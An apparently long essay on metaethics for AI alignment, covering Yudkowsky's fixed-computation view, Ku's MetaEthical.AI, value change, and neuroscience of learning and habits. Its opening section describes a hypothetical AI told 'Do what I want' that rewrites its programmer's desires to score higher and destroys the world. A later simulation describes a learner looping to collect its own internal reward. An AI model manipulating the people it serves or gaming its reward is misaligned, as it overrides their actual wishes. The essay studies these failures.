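### An AI told "Do what I want"

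Yudkowsky came close to this view in two essays from 2008. One of them, *Morality as Fixed Computation*, replies to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had asked whether Yudkowsky used "I should X" to mean that he would attempt X if he were fully informed. Yudkowsky said he didn't, and used an imaginary AI to explain why.

A programmer gives an AI a single principle, "Do what I want". The AI ends up scoring each outcome by how much it contains of whatever the programmer wants at the time, and it counts strong desires double.

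| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | 60 |

Suppose the programmer at first weakly wants X, which is hard to obtain. If the AI produces 20 units of X, it scores 20. If it instead alters the programmer to strongly want Y, which might be iron atoms, and then produces 30 units of Y, it scores 60. Yudkowsky concludes that this AI would destroy the world.

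He considers several repairs and thinks they all fail. An AI that ignored the strength of desires would still have a reason to make the programmer want something it was certain to get. Forbidding the AI to change the programmer would stop it from talking to them, because talking to people changes them. If the rules forbade only certain kinds of change, the AI would look for kinds the rules had missed.

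In the notation used for Marge, the AI maximises S(w, θ_later), a score that depends on how the world turns out, w, and on the programmer's later state, θ_later. The AI can change both. If the score depended on the programmer's present state instead, S(w, θ_now), making the programmer love iron later would not raise it. People seem to judge their own futures more in the second way. Few would welcome an offer to make them want something easy to supply and then give them plenty of it. But if θ_now meant only what the programmer wants today, the AI would also preserve today's mistakes.

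### A fixed question that can revise itself

Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the arithmetical calculator works out what 2 + 3 is, while the self-describing calculator works out what it will itself display. Only the arithmetical calculator can make a mistake, because whatever the self-describing one displays is the correct answer to its question. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the arithmetical calculator. An AI told "Do what I want" treats them as self-describing, so anything they came to want would count as right.

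Giving the AI the right question is harder because people can't state it. Yudkowsky imagines an intelligent arithmetical calculator that wants to build an AI but can't inspect its own transistors. Its question is implicit in those transistors and far too complicated to print out, so the AI would have to examine them, find the question and answer it. Rewarding the AI for agreeing with whatever the calculator displayed would be easier, but it would replace the arithmetical question with the self-describing calculator's question.

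Yudkowsky therefore takes "right" to name a fixed question. Roughly, the question is what will save his people, how everyone can have more fun, how people can get more control over their lives, and about a thousand other things. In *The Meaning of Right*, he imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He might then kill them, but that wouldn't make killing right, because "right" still refers to the question he was asking before he took the pill.

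The question can stay fixed while Yudkowsky's opinions change, because it includes the arguments that would sway him if he heard them. He regards his present values as an approximation to the ones he would hold after hearing all those arguments, in so far as that is well defined. Arguments can even change what he counts as a moral argument, provided that the change grows out of his starting point. In much the same way, legislators can use a constitution's amendment procedure to change any article, including the one on amendments, but a coup isn't an amendment even if its leaders adopt the text that legislators would have adopted. An argument and a pill might leave someone with the same new desire, but only their response to the argument would show something about what they already valued.

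One philosopher objected to this line of thought, arguing that the physical facts about a person's brain may not determine which question that person is asking. When two people disagree about what is right, one of them may have miscalculated, or they may be asking slightly different questions. Yudkowsky's essays don't provide an exact test for telling these cases apart.

### How MetaEthical.AI reads a brain

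June Ku tried to be exact in MetaEthical.AI, which she presented in 2019, by writing it as a program for a computer that has unlimited power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. In the discussion of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, a reader doubted that anyone knew how to compute everything the program required. Ku replied that, as far as she knew, only its measure of how far one can compress a description was uncomputable, and that an approximation could replace it. She had automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, since an ordinary computer can't do much with code written for an infinitely powerful one.

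The program begins by looking for the decision algorithm that a brain carries out. A causal model describes how one physical state of the brain leads to the next. A decision algorithm describes the same brain in terms of degrees of belief, preferences and decisions, and it has to match the brain's causal workings. Let f translate brain states into states of the algorithm. Starting from a brain state b, one can run the brain for a step and then translate the result, or translate b and then run the algorithm for a step. Leaving out what the person perceives, the match requires that both routes always give the same result:

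f(B(b)) = D(f(b))

where B is one step of the brain and D is one step of the algorithm.

This isn't enough to identify an algorithm. An algorithm with a single state would always pass, because every brain state would translate into that state. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* therefore sets out further requirements, and Ku looks for the algorithm that best meets them. The algorithm should compress the description of how the brain works and explain as much of the brain as possible. Its degrees of belief should be coherent, and it should be good at choosing means to its ends, including when it decides what to value. The requirements about coherence and means are a version of the philosophical principle of charity, which is to interpret people as making sense as far as possible.

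The program then assigns meanings to the algorithm's symbols. The simplest symbols refer to sensations, and others refer to logical and causal combinations of these, such as whatever caused a certain sensation. Marge's disgust can therefore be about frog legs in the world as well as her own experiences.

The program also has to identify the person's higher-order criteria, which Ku represents as a higher-order utility function. This function would include Marge's opinion that people should judge food by trying it, but not her desire for chicken. Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its algorithm would reach if it made better decisions about what to value and how to decide, and avoided unrelated distortions of value.

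### Weighing a person's possible futures

Ku first tried to extract the criteria from the brain and work with them directly, but gave this up because she came to think that brains are too messy. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, describes a kind of mess that could make extraction hard. Someone who values a friend notices that friend in the street more readily than a slight acquaintance, and has skills and habits that work best in the friend's company. These patterns can revive a fading friendship, and no single part of the brain contains the value. If higher-order criteria are similarly spread out, an AI can't simply copy them into a list.

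In the later version, the AI simulates every possible way the person could continue from their present state. Each continuation arrives at its own utility function, and the AI combines these functions into a weighted whole. A continuation gets more weight if it is likely and if its decisions about what to value do well by the person's higher-order criteria, which Ku calls optimality. It also gets more weight if it has a high degree of agential identity, a term she modelled on personal identity. This means that few of its changes in value came from anything other than satisfying those criteria. Ku includes this condition because she wants the AI to learn about the original person's dispositions, and simulations can become very different from that person.

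Suppose Marge thinks eating frogs is cruel, and suppose she has only three possible continuations. The weights below are invented, and the last column shows the result if the AI multiplies them.

| Continuation | Likelihood | Optimality | Agential identity | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts keep serving frog legs, and she comes to want them | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7% |
| She never thinks about frogs again and stays disgusted | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 33% |
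| She learns how frogs feel pain and comes to care about other animals too | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 60% |

A forecaster would expect Marge to end up wanting frog legs, but that future gets only 7% of the weight. Most of the weight goes to a version of her who will probably never exist. The Marge who stops thinking about frogs shows why optimality and agential identity are separate, because nothing distorts her values but she makes no progress by her own standards.

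The AI does this for every brain, translates the resulting functions into claims about events in the world, and looks for a compromise between people. In the original version, the functions only ranked outcomes. A reader asked how the AI would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, and Ku agreed that the functions would have to cover gambles too.

Ku starts with adult brains, and so assumes that growing up has already given people standards by which to judge later changes. A newborn presumably has few or no such standards, so nearly everything it learned would count as unrelated to its criteria, and agential identity would count against any normal childhood. Starting later avoids this problem, but the childhood that gave Marge her pity for frogs wasn't governed by earlier standards either. If her parents taught her that pity when she was six, it is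 part of the person from whom the AI starts. If an advertising campaign had the same effect on her at forty, after the AI's starting point, it would probably be a distortion. What she values therefore depends partly on when the AI starts, and it is hard to see how her own criteria could determine that.

### Distortion or taste

A reader of Ku's summary asked how to tell a distortion from a rational value, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". The reader also thought distortions accounted for much of what made people unique. People usually think of a distortion as a departure from a universal norm, and if everyone met that norm perfectly, they might all be alike.

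Ku replied that a change is a distortion only relative to the person's own higher-order criteria, not to a universal norm. She mostly doesn't believe in norms that hold for all agents. She expects people's criteria to overlap a good deal because of shared evolution, and to differ subtly because of upbringing and surroundings. Two people with the same norm could also remain different if the norm depended on their present state, as a norm of loyalty to one's existing friends would.

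This is a good answer to the worry about uniqueness. The definition applies to changes, so it leaves people's existing quirks alone. A man who loves a losing hockey team because his father took him to its games can keep loving it, unless he rejects that sort of loyalty by his own criteria.

The answer is less convincing for tastes that people haven't acquired yet. Suppose the same man moves to another city and, by association, slowly grows fond of its river. He may never have had a standard about rivers, so by Ku's definition his fondness looks like a distortion, though he probably wouldn't consider it one. Ku could say that the man has a more general standard, for instance that it is fine to become attached to the place where one lives. Most people probably do have such permissive standards. But advertisers and cult leaders also rely on familiarity, so the AI would have to find out which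 attachments the man's standard allows, and he may never have thought about that.

An AI would need to know what caused a change in someone's values before it could apply any such standards. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences over time, which an AI should ideally take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might want to ignore. If people are still forming their preferences as they decide, their later answers may be a better guide than their earlier ones. But the same change in answers could have another cause, so the paper concludes that alignment requires understanding the mechanisms of preference change. Ku's scheme also specifies whose standards make a change legitimate, but applying them requires a complete model of the brain.

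One could instead judge a change from the point of view of the person it produces. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose that an AI should improve people's well-being only within limits on how it may change them, which they call meta-preferences. One limit, reflective endorsement, depends on how dissatisfied the person would be afterwards with what had happened. On its own, this limit would allow the change that makes the programmer love iron atoms, though Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation. Judging by the programmer's present standards would rule that change out, but if those standards were poor, it might also rule out changes that the programmer would later be right to welcome.

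### Standards for judging standards

People can revise their standards too. According to Ku, a standard that a person ends up rejecting was more like a reason that other reasons outweighed, not a distortion. But a person has to judge a standard by another standard, unless it applies to itself. Someone could then question that other standard, and so on.

The fact that a criterion passes its own test is little reason to adopt it. The rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" passes its own test if the emperor says that people should follow it, but Yudkowsky says that people reject this rule even when they think they know nothing about morality. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that AI designers face a regress like the one faced by people who are uncertain about norms at higher and higher levels. In Robinson's view, existing strategies for dealing with this regress stop at a point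 that is either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement.

But some regresses are harmless. Suppose Ana wants a single figure from the arguments for 20% and 80%, and can't decide between two methods of combining them. Averaging gives 50%. A more cautious method takes the point halfway between the average and the lower figure, which is 35%. If she can't decide how to combine 50% and 35% either, she can apply both methods again, which gives 42.5% and 38.75%. The next round gives about 40.6% and 39.7%. Each round shrinks the gap to a quarter of its size and both figures approach 40%, so Ana can work out how much to give without knowing which method is better.

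This works because both methods compromise. Suppose the cautious method instead always takes the lowest figure available. The two methods then give 50% and 20%, then 35% and 20%, then 27.5% and 20%, with the higher figure approaching 20%. If Ana gave the cautious method only 1% of the weight in each round, the figures would still approach 20%, but over many more rounds. So a single uncompromising standard can decide the outcome even if the person has little confidence in it. A standard against ever revising one's values could well have this effect.

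*The Meaning of Right* accepts that justification goes in a circle. People can question any of their moral intuitions, but only by using the rest of their morality. Yudkowsky considers someone who finds interracial marriage disgusting and cites that disgust as a moral intuition. He answers that there is no general rule that people should obey their intuitions. He would argue instead that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent, and weigh that against whatever else anyone had to say. He doesn't think anything outside humanity supports the circle, or that people should want such support, because they would still have to decide whether to follow it.

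If he is right, an AI would have to work out how all of a person's standards correct one another, rather than look for one supreme criterion in the person's brain. That would probably be harder. Ku is officially neutral about what people's criteria are, but she suspects they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until they fit together.

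### When a person's standards conflict

There may be more than one way to make a person's standards fit together. A woman from a strict religious community might believe that her convictions should survive honest questioning, but also that doubts are temptations a faithful person doesn't pursue. If she questions her faith and loses it, the change meets her first standard but violates her second. If she puts her doubts aside and becomes more devout, the change meets the second but violates the first.

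Ku's AI would simulate both futures and many more, and weigh them by a higher-order utility function that had to account for both standards. If one standard were much stronger, the futures that satisfied it would dominate. If the two were about equally strong, the AI would look for a compromise between the resulting utility functions. The compromise might be mild religious observance without much conviction, which neither the doubter nor the believer would have chosen.

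Ku's principle of charity, which favors interpreting a brain as coherent, could also hide the conflict. Her program might describe the woman as having one subtle standard when she has two crude ones that clash, which would make the AI more certain of her values than she is.

In a later discussion, a reader asked Ku about people whose pursuit of status makes them want to keep further reflection from changing their moral views. Ku answered that her theory avoids biases such as status-seeking because it follows only correct reasoning from a person's standards. This answer covers people who refuse to reflect because their friends would disapprove. But the woman may refuse because one of her own standards forbids reflection, which isn't a distortion by Ku's definition.

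Kanwal and Tran would limit how much conflict an AI may cause between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. Their example is someone who works to support their family but takes on so much work that it undermines this commitment. That person can resolve the conflict by revising their income goal, because the income was only a means. Neither of the woman's standards is a means to the other. An AI that aimed only to reduce the conflict between them could weaken either one, and might pick whichever was easier. It would be safer for the AI to act only on values that both standards support, such as her concern for her sister, and leave the question of her faith to her.

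### Valuing a procedure

People sometimes care more about how a question gets settled than about the answer. In Benson-Tilsen's example, someone who values parliamentary government wants a parliament to settle matters such as the budget and what should be illegal, after its members have discussed the problem, tried to persuade one another and negotiated a plan. That person needn't have a view on these matters. Benson-Tilsen calls this kind of value a process value, meaning a value about what process a mind should use to make decisions or change itself.

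A ranking of possible worlds describes such a value poorly. Someone could construct a ranking afterwards from the parliament's decisions, but constructing it in advance might require simulating the debates in full. Searching the person's brain for preferred outcomes would therefore miss what the person valued. The value may be easier to find in other respects, because Benson-Tilsen doesn't think it is spread through the mind as a friendship is. He compares it to a table, which touches everything that rests on it but is still a separate object. If he is right, Ku's original plan to extract criteria directly might work for some criteria.

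A process value also has to deal with things that nobody foresaw. Benson-Tilsen imagines a parliament that can't understand a new technology powerful enough to take control away from it. Its members may think their procedures are complete because those procedures can handle anything brought before the parliament, but it loses power to people who do understand the technology. The new thing might even be a way of thinking, which the parliament would have to understand well enough to recognise before it could suppress it. Benson-Tilsen concludes that a process value will be replaced by other values unless it can take in new ways of thinking.

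Ana's rule about arguments is also a process value, and she presumably formed it with friends and books in mind. If an AI could argue persuasively for any conclusion, it could easily steer a person who never dismissed an argument because of its conclusion. Ana would need to extend her rule to cover such an AI, and her present standards may not determine how.

Process values are also awkward for a scheme that works by simulation. Ku's AI ends up with a utility function and acts on it. An AI could perfectly simulate every speech and vote in a parliament and then put the resulting law into effect. The citizens would get the law their parliament would have passed, but someone who values parliamentary government might still object that the parliament never met.

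## Whether a brain's policy can be separated from its learning rules

Ana's rule against dismissing an argument because of its conclusion affects both what she decides to give today and how her opinions will change over the years, so an examiner could list it under her decision policy or her learning rule. People who disagree about which of the two holds her values need a way to tell them apart. Mathematics alone doesn't provide one, because the same behaviour can always be described either way.

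### One gambler, two descriptions

Suppose a man plays two slot machines, A and B, which each pay either 1 or nothing. His learned value for each machine starts at 0.5, and his learning rate is 0.5. He plays the machine with the higher learned value, choosing A if the values are equal. His first four plays might go like this.

| Play | Machine | Payout | Learned value of A afterwards | Learned value of B afterwards |
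|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

On the fifth play he returns to A.

The natural description is that he has a simple policy at any moment, either "play A" or "play B", and a learning rule that changes it. His policy changed after the first play and again after the fourth. But he also follows a single rule that never changes. If a machine has so far paid him r_1, r_2 and so on up to r_n, its learned value is

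V = 0.5^n × 0.5 + 0.5^n r_1 + 0.5^(n−1) r_2 + … + 0.5 r_n

After three plays of B, which paid 1, 0 and 0, this gives 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.1875, as in the table. Before each play, he could work out this sum for both machines from all their payouts since he sat down, and play the machine with the larger sum. He would make the same choices without ever updating a learned value.

The same trick works for any learner. Let h be everything that has happened to the learner so far, and let θ(h) be the state that the learning rule U produces by taking in those events one at a time. Then

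λ(a | h) = π_θ(h)(a | s)

defines a policy λ over whole histories. It never changes, because everything U would have done is already part of it.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, treat agents and policies as the same thing, functions from histories to probabilities of actions. For them, a learning rule is anything that picks one policy from a given set after each history. They prove that any agent in any environment acts exactly as if it were switching between the policies in some set that doesn't contain it, and that there are infinitely many such sets. Even a thermostat acts as if it were switching between "always heat" and "never heat" depending on the temperature it registers. Whether an agent ever stops learning also depends on the chosen set. If both slot machines keep paying out now and then, the gambler keeps learning relative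 to the set of "always A" and "always B", because he never settles on either, but he does no learning relative to a set that contains his long formula.

The ambiguity of "policy" causes misunderstandings. In an online argument about evolution, one writer held that evolution had selected human policies directly. Another objected that evolution selects brains, which then learn their policies. The first writer had been using "policy" to mean all of a creature's behaviour, including its learning.

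The choice between these descriptions also matters for the view that values lie in how a person decides now. On the first description, the gambler favours machine A, then B, then A again, while on the second he has wanted to win all along and has a fixed method for trying to win.

Abel and colleagues say that their result describes only behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. An examiner with a description of the gambler's brain could tell whether he stores the number 0.1875 or remembers every play. The difference could also show in his behaviour. If he learned that machine B had been faulty on its last two plays, he could leave those plays out of the sum only if he remembered them.

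Redescription is possible inside a mechanism as well. A language model can pick up a new pattern from examples in its prompt, although its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that for one block of such a model, reading a context C before a query x gives the same output as reading x alone with slightly altered weights:

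T(C, x; W) = T(x; W + ΔW(C))

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends this to more realistic blocks. So the context can count either as part of the model's present situation or as a lesson that has changed the model. There is still a physical difference, because the stored weights remain W and the effect disappears when the context is removed.

### Fast learning in activity, slow learning in synapses

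Brains have a similar physical difference between temporary changes in neural activity and lasting changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. An examiner might therefore treat a person's current synapses and the activity they produce as the decision policy, and changes to those synapses as the result of the learning rule.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that slow learning in the brain's synapses produces a second, faster form of learning in its neural activity. They modelled the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it as a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back into itself and so can carry information from one moment to the next. A reward prediction error, representing dopamine, slowly adjusted the network's weights, which represent synapses.

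They trained the network on a long series of problems like the gambler's, with new payout probabilities each time. Then they fixed its weights and gave it more problems. The network tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard learning algorithms. Its weights could no longer change, so the learning must have happened in its activity.

The fast learner can differ greatly from the slow one. When a good left option always meant a bad right one during training, the network found the better option sooner in later problems of that kind. In another simulation, the network responded more strongly to each outcome when the payout probabilities were changing than when they were stable, as people do. Its effective learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the slow process's rate of 0.00005 for adjusting the network's weights.

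An experiment on mice supports part of this proposal. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained mice to lick one of two spouts for water. The chances of a reward at each spout changed every 60 to 80 trials, and over many sessions the mice got better at following the changes. In five mice, the researchers used light to block an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen, but only in the orbitofrontal cortex, which is part of the prefrontal cortex. These mice improved more slowly than five others.

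In mice that were already experts, blocking the enzyme had no detectable effect on how they adjusted from one trial to the next. But when the researchers briefly silenced activity in the region, the mice largely ignored which side had recently given a reward. The groups were small, and the light did not block every kind of synaptic change, but the experiments still separated the two kinds of learning. Hattori and colleagues also think that synapses may change at several speeds, even within one region. If so, there would be several places to draw the line between the brain's policy and its learning rules.

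If the gambler's brain works like the network, and we count only synaptic changes as learning, then his switching between machines is part of his policy. His synapses would hold a way of finding the better machine, and an examiner would conclude that he values winning and has no fondness for machine A. That seems right for him, but Marge's case is harder. During her first plate of frog legs, changes in brain activity alone might make her look forward to the next mouthful, while a liking that lasts until the next party presumably needs changes in her synapses. It would be odd to say that she valued the dish only once those changes happened. Synaptic changes differ from changes in activity in how they happen and how long they last, but neither difference seems to determine whether something is a value.

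### Habits and goals

Psychologists also distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. An action is goal-directed if an animal performs it because the animal expects and wants a certain result. An action is a habit if the situation triggers it directly, as a consequence of past rewards.

Devaluation experiments aim to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with a toxin while the lever is absent. They then let the rat press the lever but give it no food, so that it can't learn anything new about the result of pressing. If it presses less than before, its pressing was goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, the usual conclusion is that pressing has become a habit. The food's present worth affects a goal-directed action but makes little difference to a habit,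 which was shaped by what the food was worth during training.

Many studies have produced habits in rats through long training, although *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many others found none. The evidence from people is weaker. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to create habits by overtraining. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) also failed to detect habits, using a different test in which responding prevents the reward.

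In one well-known experiment, people with one day's training responded less for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people with three days' training kept responding. Three later studies failed to repeat this result. In two of them, most people kept responding after either amount of training, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits in a single day.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They used money as the reward and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participants money. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day did, and most students adjusted to the new values. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who didn't adjust, some of whom had misunderstood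 the instructions.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest another reason why an animal might keep responding after a food loses its appeal. After long training, the animal may expect "something tasty" instead of that particular food, and this vaguer expectation can persist.

Similar explanations might apply to the rich man who still saves every penny. He may still be pursuing a vague goal, such as security, even though his saving looks like a habit. An examiner would have to find out what he expects from saving before calling it a leftover habit.

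Habits appear in people when experimenters force them to respond quickly, but the same people act on their goals when they have more time. So a person's policy can contain both habitual and goal-directed control, and time pressure affects which one guides their behavior. Both would count among the person's values in shard theory's broad sense of the word. An AI that had to choose between them would need a reason to trust the unhurried response, and the policy alone doesn't provide one.

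### Wanting salt without having liked it

Devaluation makes a liked outcome unattractive. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) did the reverse by giving rats a need for something they had always found disgusting.

Twelve rats learned what three levers signaled. When the first lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed a lever on the opposite wall, and nothing followed the third lever. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

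After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with drugs that mimic the brain signals of a severe salt shortage. The next day, they presented the levers without liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed and nibbled it, although salt had only ever tasted horrible to them. Their behaviour towards the other levers didn't change. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, much of the old aversion returned, even though they hadn't tasted the very salty water again.

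The simple learning rule can't explain this, because V changes only when a new reward arrives. Robinson and Berridge propose that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is when it encounters the cue again. Leaving out rewards that come later, their formula is

attraction = r + log κ

where r is the value the animal has learned and κ represents the effect of its present bodily state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is −1. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the attraction is −1. If the shortage raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3 and the attraction is about 2. Marge needed one meal after another to climb from −1 towards 2, while a rat like this would get there without a taste.

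Dayan and Berridge point out that the rats must have learned that the lever predicted saltiness, separately from how unpleasant it had been. The lever's stored value was only a number, and a negative one. Remembering how salt had tasted wouldn't have helped either, since the rats had no memory of pleasant salt. Their brains had to combine what the lever predicted with what their bodies now needed.

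Some of a rat's behaviour updates more slowly. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats newly short of salt had to taste it again before they would repeat actions that had once produced it. A test of whether such a rat wants salt might therefore give different results depending on whether it measures the rat's response to a cue or its choice of actions.

The salt rats show that a brain's present state can contain much more than the values it has learned. Before the injection, the rats had learned only an aversion to the salt lever, but a full description of their brains would have revealed that they would seek out salt if they ran short of it. Someone who thinks values lie in how an animal decides now can count this as a disposition the rats already had.

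But the disposition seems to depend on the brain's reward system. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a salty taste normally lowers the activity of dopamine neurons in rats, but after salt depletion it produces larger bursts of activity than sugar does. We could say that the shortage gives the rat a new reward function, or that the rat has a single reward function that takes its bodily state into account. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* takes the second approach, modelling reward with a drive that tracks departures from bodily balance. As with the gambler, both descriptions fit the behaviour.

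### Rewards that are themselves learned

The simple learning rule treats reward and learned value as separate, but people seem able to make almost anything rewarding. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) notes that people playing the same video game may try for the highest score, race to the end or explore every corner. People can't have evolved a reward for finishing a particular game quickly, yet someone who sets out to do so is presumably pleased by a finishing time she wouldn't have cared about a week earlier.

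Rong and Kleiman-Weiner ask how children keep up the behaviour their parents rewarded when the parents aren't there. An ordinary reward learner would stop. In their simulation, such a learner moves around a small grid, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. Each step forward carries a small penalty, and with no reward left to offset it, the learner soon stops going to the square.

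They then added a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplied rewards of its own once the caregiver had left. With P equal to 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise,

total reward = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

where R_e comes from the surroundings, R_s from the caregiver and R_i from the learner's own prediction. This learner went on reaching the square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed, and it could keep learning in grids with more obstacles. When the caregiver had rewarded it for helping another player reach a goal, it went on helping.

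R_i is a learned estimate, like V, but it drives learning, like R. It belongs to the reward function only if learned rewards count as well as innate ones. When the second network had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the learner collected more and more internal reward by going round in loops, and reached the square less often. These loops are a mistake if R_i is an estimate of what the caregiver would reward, but if R_i is now the learner's own reward function, the learner values going round in loops. The simulation shows that such a mechanism can work, but not that children have one. If they do, we have more reason to doubt, as Butlin does, that people have a single reward function.

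Other learners seem to do without learned values altogether. Policy-gradient methods store only a policy and directly raise the probability of actions that turn out well. Some researchers who doubt that brains store values prefer these methods as models of behaviour. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that such learners don't need values in order to act but do need them in order to learn. In a basic method of this kind, each action a in situation s contributes to the update an amount proportional to

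G × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

The second factor is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. G is the total reward from that action onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a student finds an evening of study unpleasant, a reward of −1, but does well in an exam as a result, a reward of 10. Ignoring the delay, G is 9, so she becomes more likely to study. If the update used only the immediate reward, she would become less likely to study. The learner uses G once, as a rough estimate of the action's value, and then discards it.

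Fox and Loewenstein think this is easy to miss because so many experiments use problems like the gambler's, where the payout from a slot machine is the only consequence of playing it, so reward and value are the same. They add that the opposite kind of learner, which stores values, still needs a policy but works it out from those values when it has to act.

An examiner who looked at the student between lessons might therefore find a policy but no stored values, while another student with the same goals might have stored values but no separate policy. The students would differ in how they learn, but not necessarily in what they care about. Both methods also assume that the learner tries to maximise its total reward over time. Fox and Loewenstein doubt that real animals do this, and if they don't, there may be no single such quantity to find.

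### How a mind divides up its options

A policy and a table of learned values both need a set of situations and actions. Aronowitz argues that values also lie in how a person divides up the possibilities.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha doesn't think it's important to keep meat and dairy apart. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still counts days from sunset. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might choose a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life.

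One might object that such divisions only reflect values that lie elsewhere. That would be true of a robot whose designers first decide to reward it for getting out of mazes and then choose a simplified map for it to plan with. They would score each map by how good the resulting plans are, minus a penalty for the computation it requires. One could then infer something about the robot's reward from its map, but only because the designers had used the reward to choose the map.

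Aronowitz replies that people's divisions have other sources. In one study, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when something changed direction, in line with how the two languages describe motion. Old divisions also linger because reorganising one's memory after every change of mind would take a lot of work. So a person's divisions can carry information about their values that their present rewards don't, and this information has understandable causes. Aronowitz thinks the best explanation is that the divisions are part of what the person values.

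Aronowitz draws practical conclusions from this. In one of her examples, Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double glazing, although he knows a visible coating would protect birds better. If values were only rewards, he would value birds fully and just need to organise his thoughts better. On Aronowitz's view, someone who regularly thought this way would be ambivalent about birds, and could become consistent by changing either his categories or his explicit values. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he picks up bird-minded categories from his brother and so has some reason to start caring. Aronowitz isn't sure people will find this last conclusion intuitive.

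Aronowitz's argument shows more clearly that divisions affect choices than that they are values. French speakers presumably don't care more than German speakers about changes of direction. Masha may find her question about meat and dairy a nuisance, in which case she would reject it by her own standards. Aronowitz also knows of no experiments on whether people's past values persist in their present categories. But Masha's categories affect both what she chooses and what she learns from her choices, so an examiner who sorted her brain into a policy and a learning rule would have to put the categories in both.

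Benson-Tilsen goes further in *Ah Motiva 2* and asks where his values are when he reaches out and picks some blueberries. The circuits that control his hands work as they do because of his hands' shape. His visual cortex has had practice at finding blueberries, so he notices them more readily than other people would. His spatial memory tracks where the nearest ones are. Picking out one of these parts as the value seems arbitrary.

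An obvious objection is that hands and eyes only serve deeper circuits, which contain the real value. Benson-Tilsen answers that a person has to know what blueberries are to like them, and needs some way of interacting with them to know what they are. He accepts that differently shaped hands would do just as well, but argues that something has to play that role, and that whatever plays it is part of valuing blueberries.

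This is a good reason to doubt that an examiner could remove a value from a brain and understand it on its own. The examiner couldn't tell from a number attached to an unlabelled group of neurons that the person liked blueberries. It is less clear that everything a value depends on is part of the value. Someone who lost the use of their hands would presumably still like blueberries, which suggests that hands matter more for acquiring the liking than for keeping it. Benson-Tilsen could answer that the person's memories of blueberries now play the role their hands once did. Studying people with amnesia is one way to test how much a value depends on memories.

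## How much values change, and what happens when learning is damaged

Amnesia is an extreme case, since most people keep learning all their lives. The choice between the four views matters most in practice if people's values change as they learn. If Marge wanted the same things at fifty as at thirty, an examiner who had read her decision policy when she was thirty would have little to correct. Surveys of the same people over many years give some idea of how much values usually change. Patients whose illness or medicine has altered their learning are another source of evidence.

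### Personal values over the years

Psychologists often measure values with Shalom Schwartz's scheme of about ten broad values, such as security, power, benevolence and stimulation. In a typical survey, people rate how important each one is to them.

Such ratings can be stable in two ways. Rank-order stability means that people who care more about security than others do in one year still care more than others later. Researchers measure it with a correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the earlier order is unrelated to the later one. Average-level stability means that the group's average rating of security stays the same. If everyone's rating rose by the same amount, the average would rise but the order would stay the same.

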